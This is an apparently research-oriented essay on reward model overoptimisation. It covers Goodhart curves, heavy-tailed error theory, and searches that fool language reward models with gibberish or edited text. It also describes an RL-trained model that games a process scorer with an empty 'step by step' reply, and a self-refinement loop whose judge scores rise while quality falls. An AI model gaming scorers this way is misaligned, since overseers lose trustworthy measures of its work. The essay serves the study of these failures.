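Turner would rather train an agent that values diamonds themselves. Such an agent would avoid plans likely to fool its own judgement, since being fooled would mean fewer diamonds. Turner's later essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". One objection was that this only moves the problem, because the agent's idea of a diamond may differ from the programmer's, and what the agent considers an ingenious way to make diamonds may look to the programmer like exploiting an error.

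The same critic thought Turner had shown only that simple graders fail if nobody updates them and the search space is enormous. A grader might instead compare each plan with a billion graded patterns and return a weighted average of their grades. Losing a few patterns would hardly affect such a grader, but it could still be easy to fool. Suppose a pattern at distance d gets a weight proportional to e^(−d²), and a meaningless plan is 10 units from the best pattern and 10.5 from a bad one. The best pattern then gets about 28,000 times the weight of the bad one, so the plan earns almost the full top grade although it resembles neither. To prevent this, the grader would also have to mark plans down for being far from every pattern, much as log P(x) does for images.

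Nguyen and colleagues tested a simpler combination, the average confidence of three networks with different architectures. After 4,000 generations, evolution still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes, and the median confidence was 65.2%. The networks evidently shared some errors. When images were evolved to fool one ImageNet network, a second network with the same architecture gave them the same top label about 64% of the time. Both networks gave the same top label with more than 99% confidence for only about 6% of all the images.

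They also tested whether retraining would help, by putting the fooling images into a new class of their own, retraining the network and running evolution again. After 15 rounds of this on MNIST, new fooling images still reached 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, a single round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. Part of that drop came about because the retrained network tended to class images with this encoding as fooling images, even when they were recognisable. It put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder in the fooling class. Hill climbing against the retrained network would stall at a much lower score, but the network would also reject many good images.

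Adversarial training is a more thorough form of updating, because every training step includes a search for new errors. But it covers only small changes to real images, and developers who apply the idea to language reward models have to decide which changes to a text count as small.

Turner later narrowed the target to designs in which the agent optimises mainly or only the grader's output. This includes a hill climber whose only aim is to raise a reward model's score, but not choosing the most appealing of five plans or training a network with the help of a grader. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) treats the danger as a matter of degree. A system is more likely to exploit a helper model if it trains on the helper's output, and less likely if it pursues a goal that is largely independent of that output. More computing power for finding exploits also raises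 the risk.

Another participant in these debates proposed that a reward model only has to be right on average about the outputs the current system produces, rather than about every possible input, as long as people supply new judgements often enough. The ImageNet retraining gives this some support, but on MNIST the search found new errors after each of the 15 updates.

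## How true quality changes as a proxy score is pushed up

Training against a reward model that is right on average about a system's ordinary answers can improve those answers for a while, until the search finds answers that exploit the reward model's errors. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an early experiment in which researchers trained several language models against the same reward model to summarise Reddit posts. Some drifted further than others from the original model. People then compared the results with human-written summaries. Light training made the summaries better. With heavier training, the reward model predicted further improvement, but people liked the summaries less, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with their preferences.

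The researchers also tested ROUGE, a formula that measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. They generated up to 2,048 summaries of a post and kept the one with the highest score. Quality peaked sooner under ROUGE than under their reward models, and at a much lower level. ROUGE isn't learned and can't exceed 1, so overoptimisation doesn't require a learned scorer or an unlimited score.

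### A reward model in place of people

Measuring a precise curve takes many human judgements, which are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by using a second reward model in place of people. They defined true quality as the score given by this "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest.

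They then searched for answers with high proxy scores in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to the same prompt from a language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Both methods used only the proxy score during the search, and the gold model scored the results afterwards.

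Under both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. Larger proxies led to better gold scores, but the size of the language model that wrote the answers mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model started with better answers than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from the search, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

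These curves are averages over many prompts, and the results for single prompts are much less orderly. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the search with 10 samples returned "A sponge" (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48). With 100 samples, and again with 1,000, it returned a sentence about tornadoes (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34). With 30,000 it returned an answer about potholes, which had the highest gold score, 0.55. A sponge is the right answer, so the gold model evidently made mistakes too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curves leave out any difference between the gold model's scores and what people actually want.

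The downturn also appears when true quality is whether an answer is correct. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used best-of-n sampling with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a public reward model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% with 512 samples. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

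Overoptimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. Some methods train a language model directly on preference comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports consistent overoptimisation with three of them, in models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters.

### The two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues measured distance from the original language model by d, the square root of the KL divergence. A small change to a model's probabilities changes its average score roughly in proportion to the size of the change, but changes the KL divergence in proportion to the square of that size, so for small changes the score changes roughly in proportion to d. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) had already found that reward rose roughly linearly with d.

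If R is the average gain in gold score, the formulas that fitted best were

R = d(a − b d) for best-of-n,

R = d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant a controls the initial rise, and b controls how strongly the curve bends down. Both depend on the proxy, its training data and the search method.

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so the curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). The gain falls back to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the d and four times the KL divergence at the peak.

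For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b, which is zero at d = e^(a/b − 1). At that point the bracket in the formula equals b, so the peak gain is b times d, or b e^(a/b − 1). The gain returns to zero at d = e^(a/b), which is about 2.7 times the value of d at the peak and 7.4 times the KL divergence there. The formula can't be right very close to the start, where it gives an infinite slope. Gao and colleagues tried alternatives without that fault, but these either predicted the gain at larger distances less well or needed an extra constant.

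The researchers tested the best-of-n formula more strictly. They chose it using results for up to 1,000 samples before running the search with up to 60,000, and the gold scores followed its prediction.

They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score. It eventually rose roughly in proportion to d, and curves fitted at short distances underestimated the scores the search reached at long distances. If the proxy score were levelling off, one would expect those curves to overestimate it.

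The gold model's scores, like those of any working reward model, are bounded. Both formulas send the gold score to minus infinity, so they must fail at some point, although Gao and colleagues describe the eventual loss as unbounded.

### How many samples the downturn takes

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling has a simple formula. Rank all the answers the language model might give by proxy score, and let u be an answer's percentile, from 0 to 1. A single random answer is equally likely to have any percentile. The best of n has percentile u or lower only if all n answers do, which has probability u^n, so its density is n u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the answers that the search returns:

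log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because the average of log u for the best of n is −1/n. Once n is large, the divergence is thus close to log n − 1. Each tenfold increase in samples adds about 2.3 nats.

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.2, values chosen for easy arithmetic. The gold gain peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. It returns to zero at d = 5, or 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples.

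| Samples | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1 million | 12.8 | 3.58 | 1.02 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.00 | 0.00 |

With these values, the gain stays within 0.1 of its peak from 100 samples to 60,000. Drawing ten times the best number of samples would lose very little of the gain, and losing all of it would take more samples than anyone could practically draw. Other proxies can reduce true quality far more with far fewer samples, as Yu and colleagues found on reasoning tasks.

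The last row also needs a correction. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the formula gives only an upper limit on the KL divergence, and that it is accurate as long as the search is unlikely to draw the same answer twice. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats), but the formula's value grows without limit as the search draws more samples.

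The same thing can happen with text if the language model's highest-scoring answer is short enough. If that answer had a one-in-a-billion chance of coming up, it would appear about 200 times among 200 billion samples. The search would almost certainly return it, and the true divergence would be 20.7 nats instead of 25. More samples would not raise the score, because the search would already have found the model's highest-scoring answer, but editing that answer might.

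### Why the gold score turns down

A search for a high proxy score U selects for both true quality V and error X. If V and X are independent and follow bell curves, then on average the share of any gain in U that comes from V is

Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)),

where Var is the variance. If the two variances are equal, half of every point gained is real. The search then delivers only half the improvement that the proxy score suggests, but true quality never falls.

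Random error of this kind therefore can't explain the downturn, although heavier-tailed errors, which Kwa and colleagues study, might. Gao and colleagues think most of the downturn comes from answers unlike those in the training data, where the proxy's errors are no longer random. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to reward length itself and keep rewarding it when extra length no longer helps. They had seen this in other experiments, where models trained on such scores wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones. On this view, random error reduces a, and the proxy's errors on unfamiliar answers produce most of b.

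Pushing up an imperfect proxy doesn't always make true quality fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount and so still ranks them perfectly. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe four possible shapes for the curve of true quality: a steady rise, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and a steady fall.

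Errors in a small share of answers can make true quality fall if those answers have the highest proxy scores. Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and constructed a case where the proxy was exactly right except in the top few per cent of its scores, where true quality fell as the proxy score rose. When the faulty region was the top 5%, a search that favoured high scores but chose partly at random was already getting about 10% more true quality than best-of-n at around 50 samples. The problem appears this early because 50 samples have a 92% chance of including at least one answer from the top 5%, and best-of-n then always picks an answer from that region.

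In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, the usual penalty on KL divergence raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but didn't measurably improve the gold score at that same divergence. In effect, the penalty only stopped training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

### More comparisons move the peak slowly

Besides combining several proxies, another way to try to postpone the downturn is to collect more comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that this helped, but the pattern was less regular than for proxy size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not change the gold score, whereas training on four times as many raised it substantially.

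Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a law for the effect of data. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)).

The gain depends on the smaller of K and log M. If K is smaller, the search has stopped before achieving all the gain the proxy could provide. If log M is smaller, the data limit the gain, and further search can't increase it and may reduce it.

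They derive the law from a simplified model in which each possible answer has a true quality drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For any one prompt, only a fraction p of all answers is relevant. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, about 2pM of which are relevant to the prompt. The data reveal nothing about the rest, so a search can do no better on average than to pick the best of those 2pM. The best of N draws from a bell curve is at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean on average, and this expression grows very slowly with N. A separate argument shows that a search with a budget of K nats can't gain more than σ√(2K) on average. Together the two limits give

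gain ≤ σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Aouad and colleagues also prove that, with well-chosen comparisons, a search can achieve a gain of the same order even if the labels are noisy. They conclude that the KL budget should grow in proportion to log(pM).

More data moves the turning point only slowly because the justified budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons justify a budget only 2.3 nats larger. By this rule, moving the peak in the worked example from 6.25 to 12.5 nats would take about 520 times as many comparisons. The divergence of best-of-n also grows with the logarithm of n, so ten times the comparisons justify about ten times the samples. But the extra samples bring little extra quality. If every answer were relevant (p = 1), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the limit on the gain only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

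To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which has 70 billion parameters, as the gold model. It labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and they trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on different amounts of this data. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, ran best-of-n with many values of n, and recorded each proxy's highest average gold gain.

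For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain across ten dataset sizes, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. A line in log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. √log M had a clearer advantage for the two larger proxies. Noise flipped about a third of the labels and loosened the fits somewhat, but the best formula still explained about 95% of the variation or more. Growth this slow is well supported, but the square root is less certain for the smallest proxy.

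These experiments measured how the peak gain grows with M. The advice to set the budget in proportion to log(pM) comes from the theory, and p is hard to measure for a real dataset. The theory also bounds the gain but does not predict that it will fall. In the simplified model, the best guess is that an answer that appears in no comparison is average, so an ideal proxy would never score it above one known to be good. But a neural network also scores unfamiliar answers, and some of those scores will be much too high.

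### From sampling to editing

The peak in all these curves is in true quality, so the proxy score gives a search no reason to stop there. Khalaf and colleagues have a method for finding the best number of samples, n, but it needs true scores for some of the answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that n should be "large but not too large" and warns that the right number may be impossible to know for an individual prompt.

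The curves also can't show whether a hill climber editing a single text would stall. Best-of-n draws each answer independently, without testing whether changing one word would raise the score, so the winner among 60,000 answers could be a local peak or have thousands of better-scoring neighbours. Reinforcement learning moves in small steps, but each step changes the language model's weights, which changes the probabilities of all answers at once.

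Editing can also reach texts that sampling would almost never produce. Suppose a climber replaces a token that had a 50% chance of appearing with one that had a one-in-a-million chance. Even if the later tokens remain just as likely, the whole text becomes 500,000 times less probable. A best-of-n search would need about 500,000 times as many samples to have the same chance of finding the edited text as the original. A hill climb may make dozens of such changes, and the proxy would then be scoring texts far stranger than any in these experiments.

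KL divergence is a poor guide to how true quality would change under hill climbing. Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare search methods, because some changes to a language model increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score, while small, well-aimed changes can alter its behaviour a lot. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to raise the gold score, and also to lower it again. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. The proxy score at which quality began to fall under best-of-n sampling might therefore roughly predict where it would fall for a hill climber using the same reward model. But a search that edits text could raise the proxy score by exploiting very different errors, and true quality might then start to fall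 at a much lower proxy score.

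## Token-level search against two language reward models

Two groups have searched for strings of tokens that language reward models score highly, whether or not the strings make sense. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso searched against Starling 7B-alpha and raised the score very little. Two years later, in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found meaningless text that a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, rates far above answers written by GPT-5. The earlier search tested a theory about how large a reward model's errors can get, and that theory explains part of the difference between the results.

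### Heavy tails and light tails

The tail of a distribution holds its rarest, most extreme values. Let T(x) be the chance that a randomly drawn output scores above x. The tail is heavy if T(x) falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−cx) with c > 0, and light otherwise. For example, wealth has a heavy tail, while height has a light one.

Kwa and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that if scores have a heavy tail, a search can raise the average score by any amount while keeping the KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. It can do this by producing an enormous score very rarely. Suppose that ordinary outputs average 0 and that the chance of a score above x is 1/x³. A model that scores above 10,000 once in a thousand times raises its average by about 10 or more. Scores that high originally had a chance of one in 10^12, so their probability has grown by a factor of 10^9, whose natural logarithm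 is 20.7. Because they occur only once in a thousand times, that logarithm is multiplied by 1/1,000, and the divergence is about 0.02 nats. Scoring above a million once in 100,000 times gives a similar gain with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats.

Light tails don't allow such a large gain for so few nats. If the chance of a score above x is e^(−x), a gain of 10 made in this way takes about 10 nats, however extreme the outputs. If scores follow a bell curve, the number of nats needed rises as the outputs get more extreme.

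If true quality has a light tail and the error has a heavy one, a search can get an enormous proxy score from error alone, while true quality is no better than at the start and the KL divergence barely rises. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. To produce an example, they took an ordinary reward model as true quality and added an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. They then trained a language model with 1 billion parameters, using the sum as its reward. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" somewhat too often. By the end, the proxy score had passed a billion and the text was full of "the".

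Theorem 4 assumes that quality and error are independent, that both have light tails, and that quality has no upper limit. Under these assumptions, the average true quality of the best policy grows without limit as the penalty on KL divergence shrinks towards zero. Simulations of best-of-n sampling, with up to 65,536 samples, were consistent with this result. With bell-curve errors, true quality kept rising throughout that range. With moderately heavy tails, it usually rose and then began to fall at around 100 or 1,000 samples, and with the heaviest tail it hardly rose.

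The relevant question is whether a working reward model's scores behave as if they had a heavy tail over the range that a search can reach. No such model strictly has a heavy tail, because it can only receive a finite number of texts.

### Errors that depend on quality

Independence means that an output's quality doesn't help predict the error in its score. Kwa and colleagues say that independence seems not to hold in practice, and they give an example of how much depends on it. In the example, quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The scorer is exactly right about outputs with quality below −1 or above 1. For outputs in between, its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. At every level of quality, the errors average zero and have a light tail.

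An output has about a one in 10^23 chance of scoring above 10 by being truly excellent, and about a four in ten million chance of doing so by being middling with a lucky error. Almost all outputs that score above 10 are therefore middling. Kwa and colleagues put the limit of average quality at 0 as the threshold rises. Direct calculation gives 1, the top of the middling range, because a better output needs less luck to pass the threshold. With either limit, quality stops improving however hard one selects.

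El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error. They separate a weak form of the law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier essay with the same split into quality and error, found it implausible that the two are independent, because people usually worry about proxies that behave differently in different domains. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a later paper by the same writers, agrees that independence was probably the weakest part of the earlier work, and its heavy-tail result no longer needs that assumption.

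The light-tail result still assumes that quality and error are independent. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption and conclude that if both have light tails, dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect. The example of the middling outputs suggests that this can't hold for every kind of dependence, at least if it is taken to mean that quality will keep rising.

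Kwa and colleagues also attribute the downturn that Gao and colleagues measured to dependence, since independent, light-tailed errors would not have caused one. They suggest that searching for large errors activates features in the proxy that correlate with low quality. They leave open the possibility that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than public ones.

### The search against Starling

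Kwa and colleagues first sampled texts to see which kind of tail a real reward model's scores have. Llama 2 7B-chat generated 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, and Starling's scores for them were close to a bell curve. The results for strings of 1,024 random tokens were less clear, with one outlier that could be a sign of a heavy tail.

Sampling gives little information about the far tail, so they also searched for high scores directly. Tokens, unlike pixels, can't change by small amounts, so the gradient can only indicate which tokens might be worth swapping, and the search has to score the candidate swaps. They ran this kind of search on a string of 133 tokens for 1,000 iterations.

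The best string scored 2.24. The paper gives the mean score of ordinary text as 0.33, but its calculations are only consistent with a mean of −0.33, so the best string scored either 1.9 or 2.6 points above the mean.

The string's log-probability under Llama 2 was about −1,340, or −10 per token. A token picked at random from the model's vocabulary of 32,000 has a log-probability of −10.4, so the string was about as improbable as one particular string of random tokens. Llama 2 would need about 10^582 samples to produce it. Local search therefore reached a string that sampling never would, but gained little by doing so.

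This is reassuring for the theory. A model that used the string 1% of the time would gain at most 0.026 points, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. Best-of-n sampling reaches the same divergence with about 1.7 million samples, and Kwa and colleagues expect that kind of selection to gain far more. The string's score was too small and its probability far too low for catastrophic Goodhart, which requires huge scores from outputs that are only modestly improbable.

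The result is much weaker evidence about hill climbing. A string of 133 tokens has about 4.3 million neighbours with this vocabulary, and nobody checked whether any of them scored higher than the final string. The search may have ended close to a peak, or it may have run out of iterations while still far from one. Kwa and colleagues say that a stronger search might find more.

### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

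Zhang and colleagues used a stronger search, training a language model by reinforcement learning to produce text that a reward model scores highly. The language model was trained only on the score, without access to the reward model's weights or gradients, and with no reward for coherence and no penalty on KL divergence. Training used 10,000 prompts from real conversations. For the test, the trained model produced eight responses of up to 2,048 tokens to each of 100 new prompts, and GPT-5 answered the same prompts for comparison.

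They ran two technical variants, A and B here, against two scorers from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. These are the mean scores:

| Text | Llama-based scorer (8B) | Qwen-based scorer (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| GPT-5 answers | 17.48 | 8.12 |
| Gibberish, variant A | 33.64 | 16.86 |
| Gibberish, variant B | 43.78 | 14.81 |

On the Llama-based scorer, 97.6% of variant A's responses and all 800 of variant B's scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. On the Qwen-based scorer, 97.9% of variant A's responses and 92.9% of variant B's did. One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. Variant B returned programming terms, repeated over and over among scraps of several languages, and scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

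The search's outputs score an average of 26.3 points higher than GPT-5's answers. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a judge would prefer GPT-5's real answer about once in 260 billion comparisons.

Random tokens score badly, so nonsense that scores well must be rare. On the Llama-based scorer, Variant B started with an average of −18.15, below random tokens, and about 1% of its responses beat GPT-5's. Training then raised its average by 62 points.

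The ceiling on the score may have begun to matter by then. If the ceiling is roughly 64 points, as it is for a head of length 1 with unit gains, then a score of 43.78 means the hidden state had a cosine of 0.68 with the head, compared with 0.27 for GPT-5's answers. The eight responses to a prompt also had similar scores, with the lowest averaging 42.78 and the highest 44.54. The attacking model had evidently settled on one kind of text, but more training or a different attack might still reach a higher score.

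### A jump in the last 256 tokens

Zhang and colleagues also tested how the score depends on length. They cut variant A's responses for the Llama-based scorer at multiples of 256 tokens and scored each shortened text. The shortest had negative scores on average. Longer ones had modest positive scores that fluctuated with length, and scores at lengths up to 1,792 tokens stayed below GPT-5's average of 17.48. The score then jumped from about 7 at 1,792 tokens to above 30 at the full 2,048.

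A climber that built this text from the beginning in blocks of 256 tokens, adding a block only if the score rose, would stop at the first dip in the curve. It would never reach the last block, which brings most of the gain. At least along this route, the landscape is rugged enough to trap a climber that takes only improving steps.

But a token-level climber wouldn't have to follow this route. Successive cuts differ by 256 tokens, so they are not neighbours, and nobody scored the 255 texts between them. The score may rise steadily across those texts or jump at a single token. A climber could also start with a full-length text and swap tokens within it. Such a text has over 260 million neighbours, any of which might score higher.

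The jump could also have a more mundane cause. The attacking model was rewarded only for complete responses during training, so nothing pushed the shortened ones towards high scores. The scorer also computes its score from the hidden state at the end of the text, where the last few hundred tokens could affect the score more than all the rest. Scoring only the final 256 tokens would be a simple test.

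Reinforcement learning can shift a model from one kind of text to a very different kind even if every text halfway between them scores badly. It doesn't need a chain of improving texts, so the training's success doesn't imply that a hill climber would reach 43.78, or even 17.48.

### Length, search method or scorer

The gain of about 2 points on Starling can't be compared directly with the 62 points on Skywork, because the two models' scores are on different scales. It is fairer to compare each result with ordinary text. The gibberish found by searching against Skywork scored higher than nearly all of GPT-5's answers, whereas the best string found against Starling gained less than one would expect from choosing among ordinary texts.

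Some of the contrast disappears once we account for how improbable the text is. Suppose that each of the 2,048 tokens of Skywork gibberish contributes only 1 nat, a tenth of the figure per token on Starling, because repetition makes text predictable. A model that gave GPT-5's answers 99% of the time and gibberish 1% of the time would gain 0.26 points for about 20 nats of KL divergence, which is still a very small gain for that much divergence. The Skywork result therefore doesn't show a heavy tail in the sense of Theorem 1, and a penalty on KL divergence might have prevented it. A hill climber that uses only the score has no such penalty. The tail theorems don't cover it, because they describe how common high scores are among a model's outputs, and a rare output may still be easy to reach by editing.

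The rest of the difference could come from the length of the text, the search method or the scorer, all of which changed at once. Neither group ran its search on the other's scorer, but two other experiments partly separate these factors.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, studied process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution between 0 and 1. They took eight flawed solutions to competition problems and searched for tokens that would raise the score when inserted or added at the end. On a Skywork model with 1.5 billion parameters, the score rose from 0.24 to 0.29 with one extra token, 0.58 with 50 and 0.95 with 100. On the 7-billion-parameter version, the same search started at 0.29 and never got past 0.35, so the result depended on the scorer as well as the number of added tokens, even within one model family.

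The clearest evidence on search method comes from their third scorer, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The token search failed completely against it, as the flawed solutions scored 0.66 without extra tokens and at most 0.44 with them. But when Tiwari and colleagues trained a language model against the same scorer, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps. The model had learned to reply "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" and stop there, so its accuracy fell to zero. The reply scored well because this scorer looks for the first wrong step, and a reply without any mathematics has none.

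The token search alone would have made this scorer look robust, but it had less freedom than the trained model. It could only try to raise the score by adding tokens to a solution that still contained its mistake, whereas the trained model could leave out the solution altogether. A hill climber allowed to delete text might also have found the empty reply.

Tiwari and colleagues also varied the winning tokens slightly to see how quickly the score fell. On the small Skywork scorer, the high-scoring region around 100 optimised tokens had 2.2 times the volume of the region around random ones, and they call it a wide peak. This is some evidence that the landscape is smooth near the top, which might be unexpected given the length test on the larger Skywork model.

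Short texts can also score highly. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" On a 2-billion-parameter reward model with about 256,000 tokens, "LOVE" scored highest, at 4.56. A single swap can turn any one-token answer into any other, so "LOVE" is a proven peak among one-token answers and, barring ties, the only one.

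A gradient-guided search like the one used against Starling looked for longer answers. The best three-token answer, "LIFE" with some formatting and a full stop, scored 9.45. When the prompt asked for the best thing ever without requiring a one-word answer, a search that began with a row of x's ended at 9.68, and one that began with sensible sentences ended at 9.34. A few tokens were enough for most of the gain on this reward model, so a high score doesn't always require a long text.

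The two longer searches also ended at different texts with nearly the same score. A landscape with many local peaks of similar height would produce that result, although Christian and colleagues didn't check whether either text was a peak. Both texts were ungrammatical but still recognisably about the question, with one praising authentic love and the other denying that any single thing is best. With a small budget and a short text, the climb can end at something odd that still has some of what people like.

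### Editing rejected answers

All these searches could generate or add any text. Someone worried about hill climbing may be more interested in what happens to an ordinary answer as small edits accumulate. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) has the closest test so far, which includes the same Llama-based Skywork scorer that gave gibberish a score of 43.78.

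The experiment used 100 prompts from a standard benchmark, each with one answer that people had chosen and three that they had rejected. All the scorers in the comparison ranked these answers correctly at the start. The search edited a rejected answer until it outscored the chosen one or 512 steps had passed. At each step it tried 256 edited versions and kept the best 16 texts, which could include up to eight from the step before.

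On the 8-billion-parameter scorer, crude edits such as typing errors and shuffled words succeeded for 84% of the rejected answers. Token swaps guided by the gradient succeeded for 88%, and swaps suggested by a language model that fills in blanks succeeded for 94%. The average number of steps was between 118 and 215, counting each failure as 512. On the 3-billion-parameter scorer, the three methods succeeded less often, at 57%, 68% and 90% respectively, so size alone doesn't explain how often such edits succeed.

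A search can edit most ordinary bad answers until they score higher than a good answer, in a few hundred steps or fewer, so most of them are not stuck on low peaks. The results don't show where such a climb would end, because the search stopped as soon as it succeeded. If a rejected answer still scored lower after 512 steps, it may have been stuck at a peak, or the search may have been too slow.

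Tamber and colleagues found that many climbs that seemed to have stalled only needed more steps and more candidates. Against a model that ranks documents for a search engine, adding typing errors and shuffling words succeeded 72% of the time with fewer steps and candidates and 99.7% of the time with more. Against a version trained to resist such edits, the success rate rose from 9% to 78%.

The edited texts were mostly nonsense, though they were more readable when a language model suggested the swaps. Some of the increase in reward may have reflected real improvement. In one example, which used a reward model that Tamber and colleagues had trained themselves, the original text was a guide to making something offensive. After 195 swaps, it contained broken sentences saying that such content is dangerous and illegal, which is closer to what the judges preferred than the original was.

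This search isn't strict hill climbing either. Because it keeps 16 texts, it can follow a lower-scoring one for a while and get around a peak where a search keeping only one text would stop. The gradient-guided searches aren't strict hill climbing either. Christian and colleagues had to modify theirs because it tended to loop on short strings, which can't happen in a search that only accepts higher scores.

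No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run a strict climb on a current reward model, one edit at a time, until no edit raised the score. The computation is feasible. Proving that a 200-token answer is a peak for the Llama-based Skywork scorer would require scoring about 26 million neighbours, which takes about seven hours at 1,000 texts per second. The climb itself could require much less scoring, since a climber can take the first improvement it finds. Tamber and colleagues scored at most about 131,000 texts in any one search.

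## Repeated revision, beam search and evolution guided by a scorer

Swapping one token at a time usually damages a fluent text, so a search that works this way soon produces nonsense. If a language model proposes the changes instead, every candidate is something the model would plausibly write, and one step can replace a sentence or the whole text. The neighbours of a text are then its possible revisions. Nobody can list them all, because the model draws each one at random, so when the search stops finding improvements, that doesn't prove it has reached a peak.

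The scorer is often a language model too. Developers ask this model, called a judge, to score work against a list of criteria. The scores usually have a fixed maximum that good work can reach, so this limit affects real searches much more than a reward model's maximum, which is much harder to reach.

### Essays revised for a judge

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, gave an early demonstration with 23 college application essays. One model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, acted as both judge and author. It commented on an essay, marked it out of 10 overall and on criteria such as style, depth, detail and grammar, and then rewrote it in response. Each essay went through five revisions. Pan and colleagues also hired 23 people who had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject to mark the essays against the same criteria. Three people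 marked each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same series of revisions.

When GPT-3.5 played both roles, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar marks. The judge's marks then rose well above the human marks and levelled off, while the human marks fell in the final round. Grammar was the only criterion on which the human raters agreed that the essays kept improving. On the others, their marks stopped rising after one revision or later fell.

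The judge's marks depended on the earlier conversation as well as the essay. A second GPT-3.5 judge, which saw each version without that conversation, gave marks close to the human ones. In the main experiment, author and judge each saw either one or three earlier rounds. The judge's marks diverged from the human marks when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and more so with three than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the criteria in the same way.

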